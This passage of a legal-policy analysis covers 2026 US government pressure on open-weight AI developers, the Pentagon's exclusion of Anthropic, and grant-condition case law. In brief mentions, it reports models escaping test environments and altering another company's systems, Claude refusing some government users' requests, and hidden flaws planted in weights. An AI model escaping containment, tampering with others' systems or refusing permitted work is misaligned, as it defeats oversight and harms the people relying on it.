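Developers also use distillation to make smaller, cheaper models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Kratsios as saying that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, and that only large-scale, covert copying of American technology was unacceptable. On this view, Moonshot's offence was theft, whether or not it released its weights.

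The security case against Kimi K3 was weaker than the alarm suggested. On 23 July, British and American government testers published a joint evaluation that found the model significantly worse at hacking than other frontier models. This was four days before Moonshot released the weights, which shows that governments can sometimes test an open-weight model early enough to act on the result.

Senior officials nevertheless reconsidered restrictions. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, a summary of New York Times coverage, reports that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles debated them with Treasury Secretary Bessent and Commerce Secretary Lutnick. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. Some of the officials who had resisted such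 ideas in 2025 had left the government.

The Entity List would have been poorly suited to restricting American use of Kimi K3. It mainly limits what people may send to a listed company, whereas Americans who use the model download files from its developer. Listing the developer might still have deterred many businesses by making them afraid to deal with it.

One of Axios' sources thought officials would not need a ban. This person described a "slower and more durable" approach that combined procurement rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure on American companies that used Chinese models. This informal pressure targets a model's users instead of its developer. The US government has little leverage over Moonshot but may have a great deal over an American bank or software company. Officials could lawfully criticise such a company's choice of model, though a threat to punish it would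 raise the questions in *Vullo*.

The administration backed off after an outcry from technology companies and turned to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder. Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit, due in September, may also have been a reason. Industry officials expected no harsh measures before then.

### The letter of 24 July

The best-known part of the outcry was an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia, Palantir and Meta were among the first to sign. Microsoft's copy has an expanded list of more than 250 organisations, which includes Google, Amazon, OpenAI, IBM, Hugging Face and Mozilla but not Anthropic.

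Many signatories had a financial interest in open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, cloud companies rent out the servers, and software firms use open models to avoid paying for closed ones. The president of Replit, a coding company that signed, told Fortune (2026) that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure".

The signatories asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also asked the government not to confuse ordinary distillation with theft, and to address unlawful copying through targeted legal and commercial measures.

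They conceded that open weights "carry real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of published weights and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that outside researchers can find flaws in an open model that a closed developer might miss. They added that closed models can also fail or be hacked, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

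This answer is most convincing for software, where a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it quickly, and less convincing for biological weapons. The signatories also wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is a difficult standard for weights because the files may be on thousands of computers by the time someone has demonstrated the harm.

The letter does not mention China by name or the government's plan to test models before release. Its signatories opposed prohibition and early restrictions, and a voluntary test lasting up to 30 days is arguably neither. The exemption that followed therefore gave open developers more than the signatories had asked for.

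### What OpenAI and Anthropic wanted

Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI then signed the letter. This did not necessarily contradict its warnings, because a company can want models evaluated and still oppose a ban. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly. OpenAI had also published an open model itself.

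Accounts conflict about what the two companies said in private. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that both had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told Axios that he had not been part of any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models, which leaves open whether colleagues had. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors.

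Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent attacks, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt from the tests.

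Amodei agreed with the signatories that open models increase competition and give customers more control, but doubted that these models necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defence would take years.

Amodei's proposal could block particular open models, though it would not ban them as a category, because a mandatory test has little point if developers may publish models that fail it. Open developers would also have fewer ways to pass, since they could not rely on a classifier as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Amodei thought research might produce better safeguards for open weights, and he wanted testing to determine how much risk open weights add.

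### What officials disclosed on 4 August

Outsiders know about the unpublished framework from people briefed on it. They told Axios that it defines a covered model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either of those terms. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) adds that the relevant capabilities are in cybersecurity and hacking, as measured by benchmarks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have covered models, while SpaceX and Meta might not.

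Two sources confirmed the exemption to Reuters (*Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models*, 2026). According to Axios, the framework also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

That assurance does not cover the period before the upload, when officials would have to act. Developers of open models need not expect routine requests for testing, but nothing known about the framework would prevent an official from phoning one of them. The framework also leaves the Commerce Department's export powers unchanged.

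It is unclear from public accounts how the exemption applies to a company that moves between closed and open releases. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was closed, but in August the company planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. If a developer offers a very capable model as a service for two months and then publishes the weights, officials could treat the first release as a closed model and ask to test it.

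The exemption may also be temporary. Officials told companies at the 4 August meeting that they were considering adding open models later, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). Officials could do so without a vote in Congress or a public notice, and a developer outside the meetings might not learn of the change until someone called. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that the government might need to classify the tests, but told Mitchell there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, filed a freedom of information request for the text.

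### Why officials left open models out

The administration has not publicly explained the exemption. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes it partly to the industry campaign. The timing is consistent with this explanation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Bessent and Lutnick in the week before the announcement, and Nvidia staff attended the meetings about the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). But the campaign was mainly about restrictions on Chinese models, and there is no public record of Huang asking for an exemption from testing.

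The administration may also have wanted to avoid strengthening a few closed companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, thought the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. This would be consistent with the Action Plan and Sacks's complaints.

A practical explanation for the exemption is that it made little difference at the time. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that open models did not yet match the most advanced American products. If the framework covers only models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, most American open models would have fallen outside it even without the exemption. The exemption will matter much more if an American company prepares to publish a model as capable as the ones the government now tests.

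Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that the framework was never "the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen models, because it depends on companies that want to cooperate with Washington. That is a good reason not to expect Chinese developers to take part, but it does not explain why officials exempted Meta and Nvidia.

### Whether the government should review open models

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that publishing a model's weights should not excuse a company from reducing foreseeable risks. He gives the example of Meta, whose Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test because of a vendor's mistake and altered another company's systems. He sees no reason to test its successor less rigorously just because Meta plans to release the weights. Closed models caused some of the most disturbing incidents of the summer, but he notes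 that Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, without breaking into anyone else's systems.

Critics say testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can sometimes remove a closed model's safeguards too, through fine-tuning or distillation. His reply is only partly convincing, because a closed model's developer can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. A better reply is that testers could examine the open model with its safeguards removed, as an attacker would use it.

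MacCarthy also thinks the government could enforce a ban on a model that failed. Most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these companies. A ban would keep a dangerous model away from ordinary businesses and make it harder for criminals to find. It would not stop everyone, as the spread of the leaked LLaMA weights showed, and MacCarthy accepts that dealing with offshore servers would require cooperation with China.

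The opposing argument is that if American releases become slower or rarer, more governments and start-ups will build on Chinese models, which are already widely used. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, and developers have built more than 200,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Sharma expects dependence on Chinese models to grow because users need more than the current weights, such as chips, cloud services, trained engineers and the next version.

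These are good arguments against stopping American releases, but a 30-day test would do much less damage than a ban. Much depends on whether the government would use the test to delay releases further. MacCarthy, like Conner, doubts that the framework is really voluntary. An open developer that submitted its model might be asked to delay, with no agreed standard for satisfying the reviewers. It would also have to pay for secure storage and detailed access logs, which would be harder for a small company than for Google.

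Some experts think the exemption itself helps China. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, told Axios that it could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". Both sides could be right. Voluntary American tests can't bind Chinese developers such as Moonshot, so testing only closed American models slows those models relative to Chinese open ones, and extending the tests to American open models would slow them too.

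A narrow review would avoid most of these drawbacks. If it covered only open models whose hacking or biological abilities went well beyond anything already available for download, it would affect very few releases, and those are the ones where a delay could do some good. The argument about Chinese developers is much stronger against a review that is broad, slow or vague. The 2026 framework would be a poor basis for a narrow review because its terms are undefined.

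### Pending bills and the position in December 2026

The administration's policy on open weights remained unsettled after August. A White House technology strategy published that month listed 15 critical areas without mentioning open weights, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026). The omission proves little, since the strategy's lists are explicitly incomplete. In September, Sharma wrote that every restriction Congress had enacted on Chinese models worked through government purchasing, and that a ban on downloading them might be unlawful. The Chinese government was reportedly considering export controls on its laboratories' most advanced weights.

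Several bills in Congress would replace informal requests with formal powers. The most detailed on open weights is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. Its July text applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which clearly includes publishing weights. Sharing a model mainly so that others can evaluate it does not count as deployment.

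The bill also lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification". A company that released the weights of a model it had previously sold as closed would therefore have to reassess the model's catastrophic risks and publish a new report on its abilities and risks by the time of release. Developers below the computing threshold would have no such duty.

The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development or release after finding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for example by giving substantial help in making a biological weapon. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could get a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. These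 are some of the safeguards the judges in *Bernstein* found missing from the encryption rules.

The July version would also have limited informal pressure by making these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer have credibly threatened export controls on those grounds, a threat that the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June had made credible. They could still have cited other grounds, such as espionage or a less immediate danger.

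Trahan has since revised the bill. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the new version with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a House discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act goes furthest, requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model. If that requirement covers open weights, it would invite a challenge as a prior restraint, because developers would need a licence to publish.

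Other proposals would also restrict model releases. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A 2025 bill described by Biometric Update would bar companies from deploying the most powerful models, expressly including by open-source release, unless they complied with a federal evaluation programme. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, so developers still needed no federal approval to publish weights.

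No US developer is publicly known to have held back weights at the government's request. This is weak evidence that officials never asked, because a company that agreed would have little reason to disclose it. Frequent secret requests seem unlikely because the administration had publicly encouraged open models and declined to test them. A single request about an unusually capable model would be easier to hide, and the exemption would not have ruled it out.

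## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and conditions in government contracts

Officials have more leverage over a company when they are buying from it than when they can only ask it to hold back a model, because they can write a demand into the contract and go to a competitor if the company refuses. The Pentagon made such a demand of Anthropic, and after the company rejected it in February 2026, the administration tried to shut Anthropic out of all federal work. The dispute was about how the military could use a closed model. Nobody was proposing to publish the model's weights, so anything the dispute implies about open releases is an inference.

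### What each side wanted

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, used special versions called Claude Gov. Anthropic's usage policy for the military permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had not treated these limits as a security risk before the dispute. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

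That autumn, the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth thought no supplier should have a veto over the military. In January he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so by then Anthropic was asking for an exception to a general rule.

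In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks the military faces uncertainty if the supplier of an essential system reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch.

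Hegseth wanted more than that, and at a meeting on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He would also designate it a supply-chain risk, which restricts agencies' or contractors' use of a supplier on security grounds. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

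### The February orders and the two designations

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump announced on social media that federal agencies must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave some, including the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer that supplies the military from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

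The formal designations followed on 3 March. Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief that they rested on two statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts. Section 3252 of title 10 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. Section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing, covers sabotage and attempts to "otherwise manipulate" a wider range of technology.

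| Action | Statute | What it restricted | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to agencies | None cited | All federal use of Anthropic's products | Unlawful retaliation (California, August) |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors | None, as the government later conceded | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | Unlawful (California, August) |
| First designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Anthropic's products in purchases for national security systems | Unlawful (California, August) |
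| Second designation | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Claude in the Pentagon's systems and in contractors' Pentagon work | Upheld 2–1 (D.C. Circuit, September) |

### How much pressure the Pentagon could apply

Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would cut its revenue from military contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, so most of the estimated loss would have come from other customers. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic to ask what the orders meant for them. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

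The orders frightened customers even where they had no legal force. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told the California court that military contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon. They even said the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system. But Hegseth never withdrew his post, and Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case, noted that the Pentagon could enforce it by quietly denying future contracts to companies that ignored it.

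Anthropic did not give in, even under this much pressure. It had a large commercial business and saw the restrictions as part of its purpose. The Pentagon also needed Anthropic less than the threats implied, because OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. A smaller supplier, or one that cared less about the disputed term, might well have given in. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

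### The rule that protects contractors

In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court held that the government may, like a private business, decide whom to deal with and on what terms. It can reject a model for being expensive, inaccurate or unsuitable for combat, and no supplier has a First Amendment right to a sale.

Two decisions from June 1996 limit that freedom. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr*, a Kansas trash hauler who had criticised his county's commissioners lost his county contract. In *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake*, an Illinois towing company lost its place on a city's list of approved firms after its owner refused to contribute to the mayor's campaign and supported an opponent. The Supreme Court ruled for the contractors in both cases, 7–2. It held that the First Amendment protects independent contractors from losing government work because of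 their speech or political loyalties, much as it protects public employees.

Under *Umbehr*, a contractor claiming this protection must first show that its speech on a matter of public concern was a substantial or motivating reason for the termination. The government can still win by proving that it would have ended the contract anyway, or that its legitimate interests as a buyer outweigh the contractor's interest in speaking. For example, a county might drop a contractor whose public attacks on colleagues made it impossible to coordinate the work.

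*Umbehr* also concerned a contractor who already had a relationship with the government. The justices left open whether a company bidding for its first contract has the same protection. An open-weight developer seeking its first agency contract therefore has less certain protection than one that already sells to agencies.

### Why the California court found retaliation

Lin temporarily blocked the February orders and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that *Umbehr*'s more lenient balancing test did not apply, because the government had done far more than end a contract. Officials were using the government's power to regulate and punish when they banned Anthropic from every agency and told private companies to avoid it. She added that Anthropic would win even under the lenient test.

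Under the usual test for retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected activity, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from continuing, and that the activity was a substantial reason for the response. The government argued that statements connected with contract negotiations were not protected speech. Lin cited *Vullo*, in which the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument that pressure on business relationships had nothing to do with expression.

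Much of her evidence on motive came from the government's own documents. Hegseth's post complained of Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". The Pentagon's only risk analysis was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who was also negotiating the contract. He wrote that Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because it was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days after the date on the memo, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which seems inconsistent with suspecting the company of sabotage.

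The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the term quietly. Lin found that it had not proved this. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the undisputed evidence showed that the company could not reach or change a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government stopped relying on that claim and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it.

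Lin also held that section 3252 did not cover Anthropic, because she read it as aimed at covert sabotage, and that the government had violated due process by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand. At a hearing, she had asked a government lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment, a question she considered already settled. He would not give a yes or no answer.

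Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude through lawful means.

### Why the appeals court disagreed

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed only the section 4713 designation. In April it refused to block the designation while the case continued but agreed to decide quickly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

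Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. In the passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he relied on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had responded with a $200 million contract. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating, acting only after the company rejected the "all lawful uses" term. Katsas dismissed Hegseth's insults as rhetoric and concluded that "the nub of this dispute was contractual".

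He also found enough evidence of a security risk. The restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed. He held that prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion afterwards were enough for due process. Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026) contains these excerpts.

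Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority accepted the Pentagon's broad definition, under which a person manipulates a doorknob by turning it, whatever the motive. Henderson thought the surrounding words, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", showed that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means, so she did not need to decide the First Amendment claim. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own account of the law points to different threats.

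The two rulings can coexist because they concern different actions under different statutes. Together they let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own supply chain but stop it from cutting Anthropic off from everyone else. The judges disagree about why the government acted. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic's advocacy could not explain the exclusion because the Pentagon had tolerated it for years, while Lin ruled out the usage restrictions because the Pentagon had tolerated those too. The causes are hard to separate because in late February Anthropic both rejected the new term and said so publicly.

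Katsas's explanation is the more natural one for a decision to stop buying Claude, since buyers who cannot get a term they consider essential usually look elsewhere. But it does not explain why the Treasury and the federal personnel office also had to stop using Claude. A purely contractual motive is also hard to reconcile with Michael's memo, which lists Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons for treating the company as a threat.

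On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, says the decision leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a risk. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians support a rehearing, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

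Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because that court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request was publicly known by early December.

### Purchasing rules and open models

No publicly known federal purchasing rule forbids suppliers from publishing weights, and several existing rules suit open models. In April 2025, guidance from the White House budget office told agencies to avoid becoming dependent on one vendor. Open weights make this easier because an agency can move the same model between cloud companies. The guidance also told agencies to favour American AI, which disadvantages Chinese open models. Executive Order 14319, signed that July, requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral.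 It tells the budget office to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose their weights to show compliance, which protects closed suppliers and does not penalise open ones.

Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule may also favour open models, since many open licences place almost no limits on use. Meta's licence did prohibit military use, but in November 2024 the company exempted American security agencies and their contractors.

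The Pentagon's main security argument against Anthropic would be weaker against an open-weight supplier. The Pentagon could run the model on its own computers and retrain it to stop refusing orders, and the supplier could not withdraw it. The supplier could still have hidden a flaw in the weights during training, although outside researchers would have a chance to find it.

No leading American open-weight developer is publicly known to depend mainly on federal sales. Meta earns most of its money from advertising and gives its Llama models away. When the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, approved Llama for agencies in September 2025, it had no price to negotiate. Meta would lose little if the government carried out a threat to stop using Llama. Nvidia sells most of its chips to private companies and has more to fear from export controls than from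 losing federal contracts.

Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI have more federal business to lose, and all have published open-weight models. Open releases are a small part of what they do, so an official could probably persuade one of them to drop a release more easily than the Pentagon could persuade Anthropic to drop its restrictions.

A ban on doing business with a developer would be less effective against open-weight models than against Claude. A military contractor that had downloaded a free model could keep running it without paying or contacting the developer. To stop that, the Pentagon would have to ban the model itself from its contractors' work, as the section 4713 designation does with Claude.

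### Three terms in one contract

Suppose the Pentagon wants to buy a model that finds flaws in military networks. The likely supplier publishes the weights of its general-purpose models and also sells payroll software to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The Pentagon considers three contract terms.

The first requires the supplier to keep the weights of the delivered model secret. This is almost certainly lawful, even if weights are speech. The Pentagon is paying for a tool that would lose much of its value if its targets could study it, and the supplier is free to decline the contract or to publish its other models. Courts routinely enforce promises of secrecy. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's agreement to submit his writings to the agency before publishing them, even though his book revealed no classified information.

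The term would be harder to apply if the supplier had built the military model from public weights, because the supplier could keep its changes secret but could not make the original weights private again.

The second term bars the supplier from publishing any comparable model while the contract lasts. The Pentagon has a plausible reason, since an enemy might use a similar model to work out how the military one behaves. A narrow version would probably survive a constitutional challenge, for example one that covered only models the supplier trained on Pentagon data or derived from the delivered weights, and that expired after a year.

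If "comparable" meant any model of similar ability, the Pentagon would control work it had not paid for. The supplier would have to ask officials before each release whether the new model was too similar, giving those officials much of the power that the Ninth Circuit panel objected to in *Bernstein*. The Supreme Court has been suspicious of funding conditions that reach beyond the funded work, though mostly in cases about grants. TPAF (2026), a taxpayers' group that supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, argued that the government had imposed unconstitutional conditions "outside relevant contracting". That argument fits a contract term this broad better than it fits the dispute over how the Pentagon could use Claude.

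If the supplier refused the term and lost the sale, the government would cite Katsas's ruling and say it had acted because of a contract dispute. The supplier could answer that the "all lawful uses" term governed how the military used a product, whereas this term restricts what the supplier may publish. By refusing it, the supplier would be insisting on its right to publish, so a court could not easily separate the refusal from the speech. This argument works only if publishing weights is speech, and a first-time bidder would also face the question that *Umbehr* left open.

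The third term is the hardest of the three to defend, because a supplier that publishes any weights loses its unrelated contracts, including the one for payroll software. Publishing weights doesn't make the payroll software worse, so the government could not easily show that its interests as a buyer outweigh the supplier's interest in publishing. The supplier already has the payroll contract, so *Umbehr* applies. Lin objected to the same feature in the February orders, which punished Anthropic through agencies and companies that had no part in the dispute.

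If weights are not speech, the supplier would lose most of its First Amendment argument, unless officials were really punishing it for something it had said. It could still rely on the payroll contract and the ordinary purchasing rules, which limit the reasons an agency can drop or ban a supplier. Lin's due process ruling also rested partly on the right to be considered for government contracts on equal terms, a right that does not depend on what the company publishes.

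The Pentagon might try to avoid these problems by designating the supplier under section 4713. The designation would be hard to justify even on the majority's broad reading, because publishing one model's weights does not change how another model works on the Pentagon's computers. The government could argue that publication helps enemies disrupt the military model, but the statute addresses what the supplier itself might do to the system.

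An official who wanted the effect of the third term would be unwise to put it in writing. She could tell the supplier informally that open releases were making her colleagues nervous, then let the payroll contract expire and choose a competitor on price. The supplier might suspect the reason, but it would have to prove it, and its wish to bid again next year would discourage it from challenging the decision.

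## Conditions on research grants and government computing

Universities and non-profit laboratories often depend on the federal government for research money and computing time. An agency that provides either can set terms, which could include keeping a model's weights private. No federal grant is publicly known to contain such a term, and the main federal programmes for AI research mostly favour publication. The closest court case concerned an artificial heart, so applying it to weights is an inference.

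### The artificial heart contract

In August 1989 the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of the NIH, announced a five-year research project on an artificial heart and planned to pay two institutions about $1.5 million each. Philip Oyer, a Stanford surgeon who had worked on such devices for almost twenty years, submitted a proposal, but Stanford objected to a confidentiality clause that required researchers to give 45 days' notice before publishing preliminary findings. If the contracting officer objected to publication, the researchers could file a claim, which he had another 60 days to decide, and after that they could only sue.

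Stanford and the institute negotiated through the summer of 1990 without agreeing. The institute then withdrew the contract and a week later gave it to St. Louis University, which apparently accepted the clause. Stanford sued and won in *Board of Tr. of Leland Stanford Un. v. Sullivan* (Greene, 1991).

The government conceded that it could not impose such a clause on scientists it did not fund, so the case depended on whether funding the research made a difference. Judge Harold Greene, a federal trial judge in Washington, held that the clause was a prior restraint even though the delay might be temporary. He also explained why *Rust v. Sullivan*, which the Supreme Court had decided a few months earlier, did not permit the clause.

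In *Rust*, the justices upheld rules that barred staff at federally funded family planning clinics from discussing abortion with patients. They reasoned that the government may pay for one activity without paying for its alternatives. MTSU's *Rust v. Sullivan* quotes Chief Justice William Rehnquist's example that Congress could fund a National Endowment for Democracy without also funding the promotion of communism. The organisations that ran the clinics could still advocate abortion through separate programmes, and the justices distinguished the rules from conditions restricting what a recipient does outside the funded programme.

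Greene thought Stanford's clause was a condition of that second type, because Oyer's team could not discuss the project's findings even on their own time or with private money. He also relied on a passage in *Rust* that described universities as a traditional sphere of free expression, where the government may not impose vague or overbroad conditions. The clause let the contracting officer block findings that "could create erroneous conclusions which might threaten public health or safety", or that might have adverse effects on the agency. Greene asked how anyone would measure such a threat, and noted that the officer was apparently neither a doctor nor a scientist. With a standard this vague, a careful researcher would publish nothing without permission. He ordered the government to give Stanford the contract without the clause.

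Greene's point about vagueness is the stronger of the two. The clause covered findings from a project that the government was paying for, which sounds much like the programme in *Rust*. He answered in a footnote that only an intrusive inquiry into Oyer's thinking could show whether Oyer had learned something from the project or from his earlier work. That answer is much less persuasive for weights, because a model's weights are a file and a computer centre's records can show who trained it there. An agency could therefore restrict the file it paid for without restricting what the researchers know.

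The decision also comes from a trial court, so other judges do not have to follow it. Kraemer and Gostin (2012), in *The Limits of Government Regulation of Science*, called it the most pertinent case on publication limits in grants for unclassified research. They also wrote that no court had directly ruled on the terms agencies increasingly used for "controlled unclassified information" (sensitive but not secret material). Writing during the bird flu dispute, they thought the government could have violated the First Amendment if it had enforced its request by withdrawing research money.

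### Conditions that reach outside the programme

The Supreme Court returned to the question in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had offered billions of dollars to organisations fighting HIV/AIDS abroad, on two conditions. Recipients could not spend the money promoting prostitution, and they had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing it. Several organisations wanted to stay neutral, partly because they worked with prostitutes to prevent infections.

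The justices struck down the second condition by six votes to two. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in the opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, that an organisation that dislikes a funding condition should usually decline the money. But he distinguished conditions that define what the government is paying for from those that use the money to control speech outside the programme. The first condition, which nobody had challenged, already barred the use of federal money to promote prostitution, so the second had to do something more. It affected what the organisations could say with their own money.

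Roberts admitted that the line is "hardly clear", because an agency can describe its programme in a way that includes the condition. For example, the Energy Department could announce a programme for "secure AI research by institutions that do not publish weights". The Court has held that the government cannot always escape the First Amendment by redefining a programme in this way, but it has given no formula for deciding when it can.

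The government also proposed that the organisations set up separate affiliates to express other views. Roberts rejected this because an organisation that has declared a belief cannot sincerely contradict it through an affiliate. A ban on publishing weights would not require anyone to declare a belief, so an agency would have a better defence if it let a laboratory publish through an affiliate. But the affiliate would have to be a practical option, and a university group with six researchers might not be able to staff one.

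### The Harvard funding case

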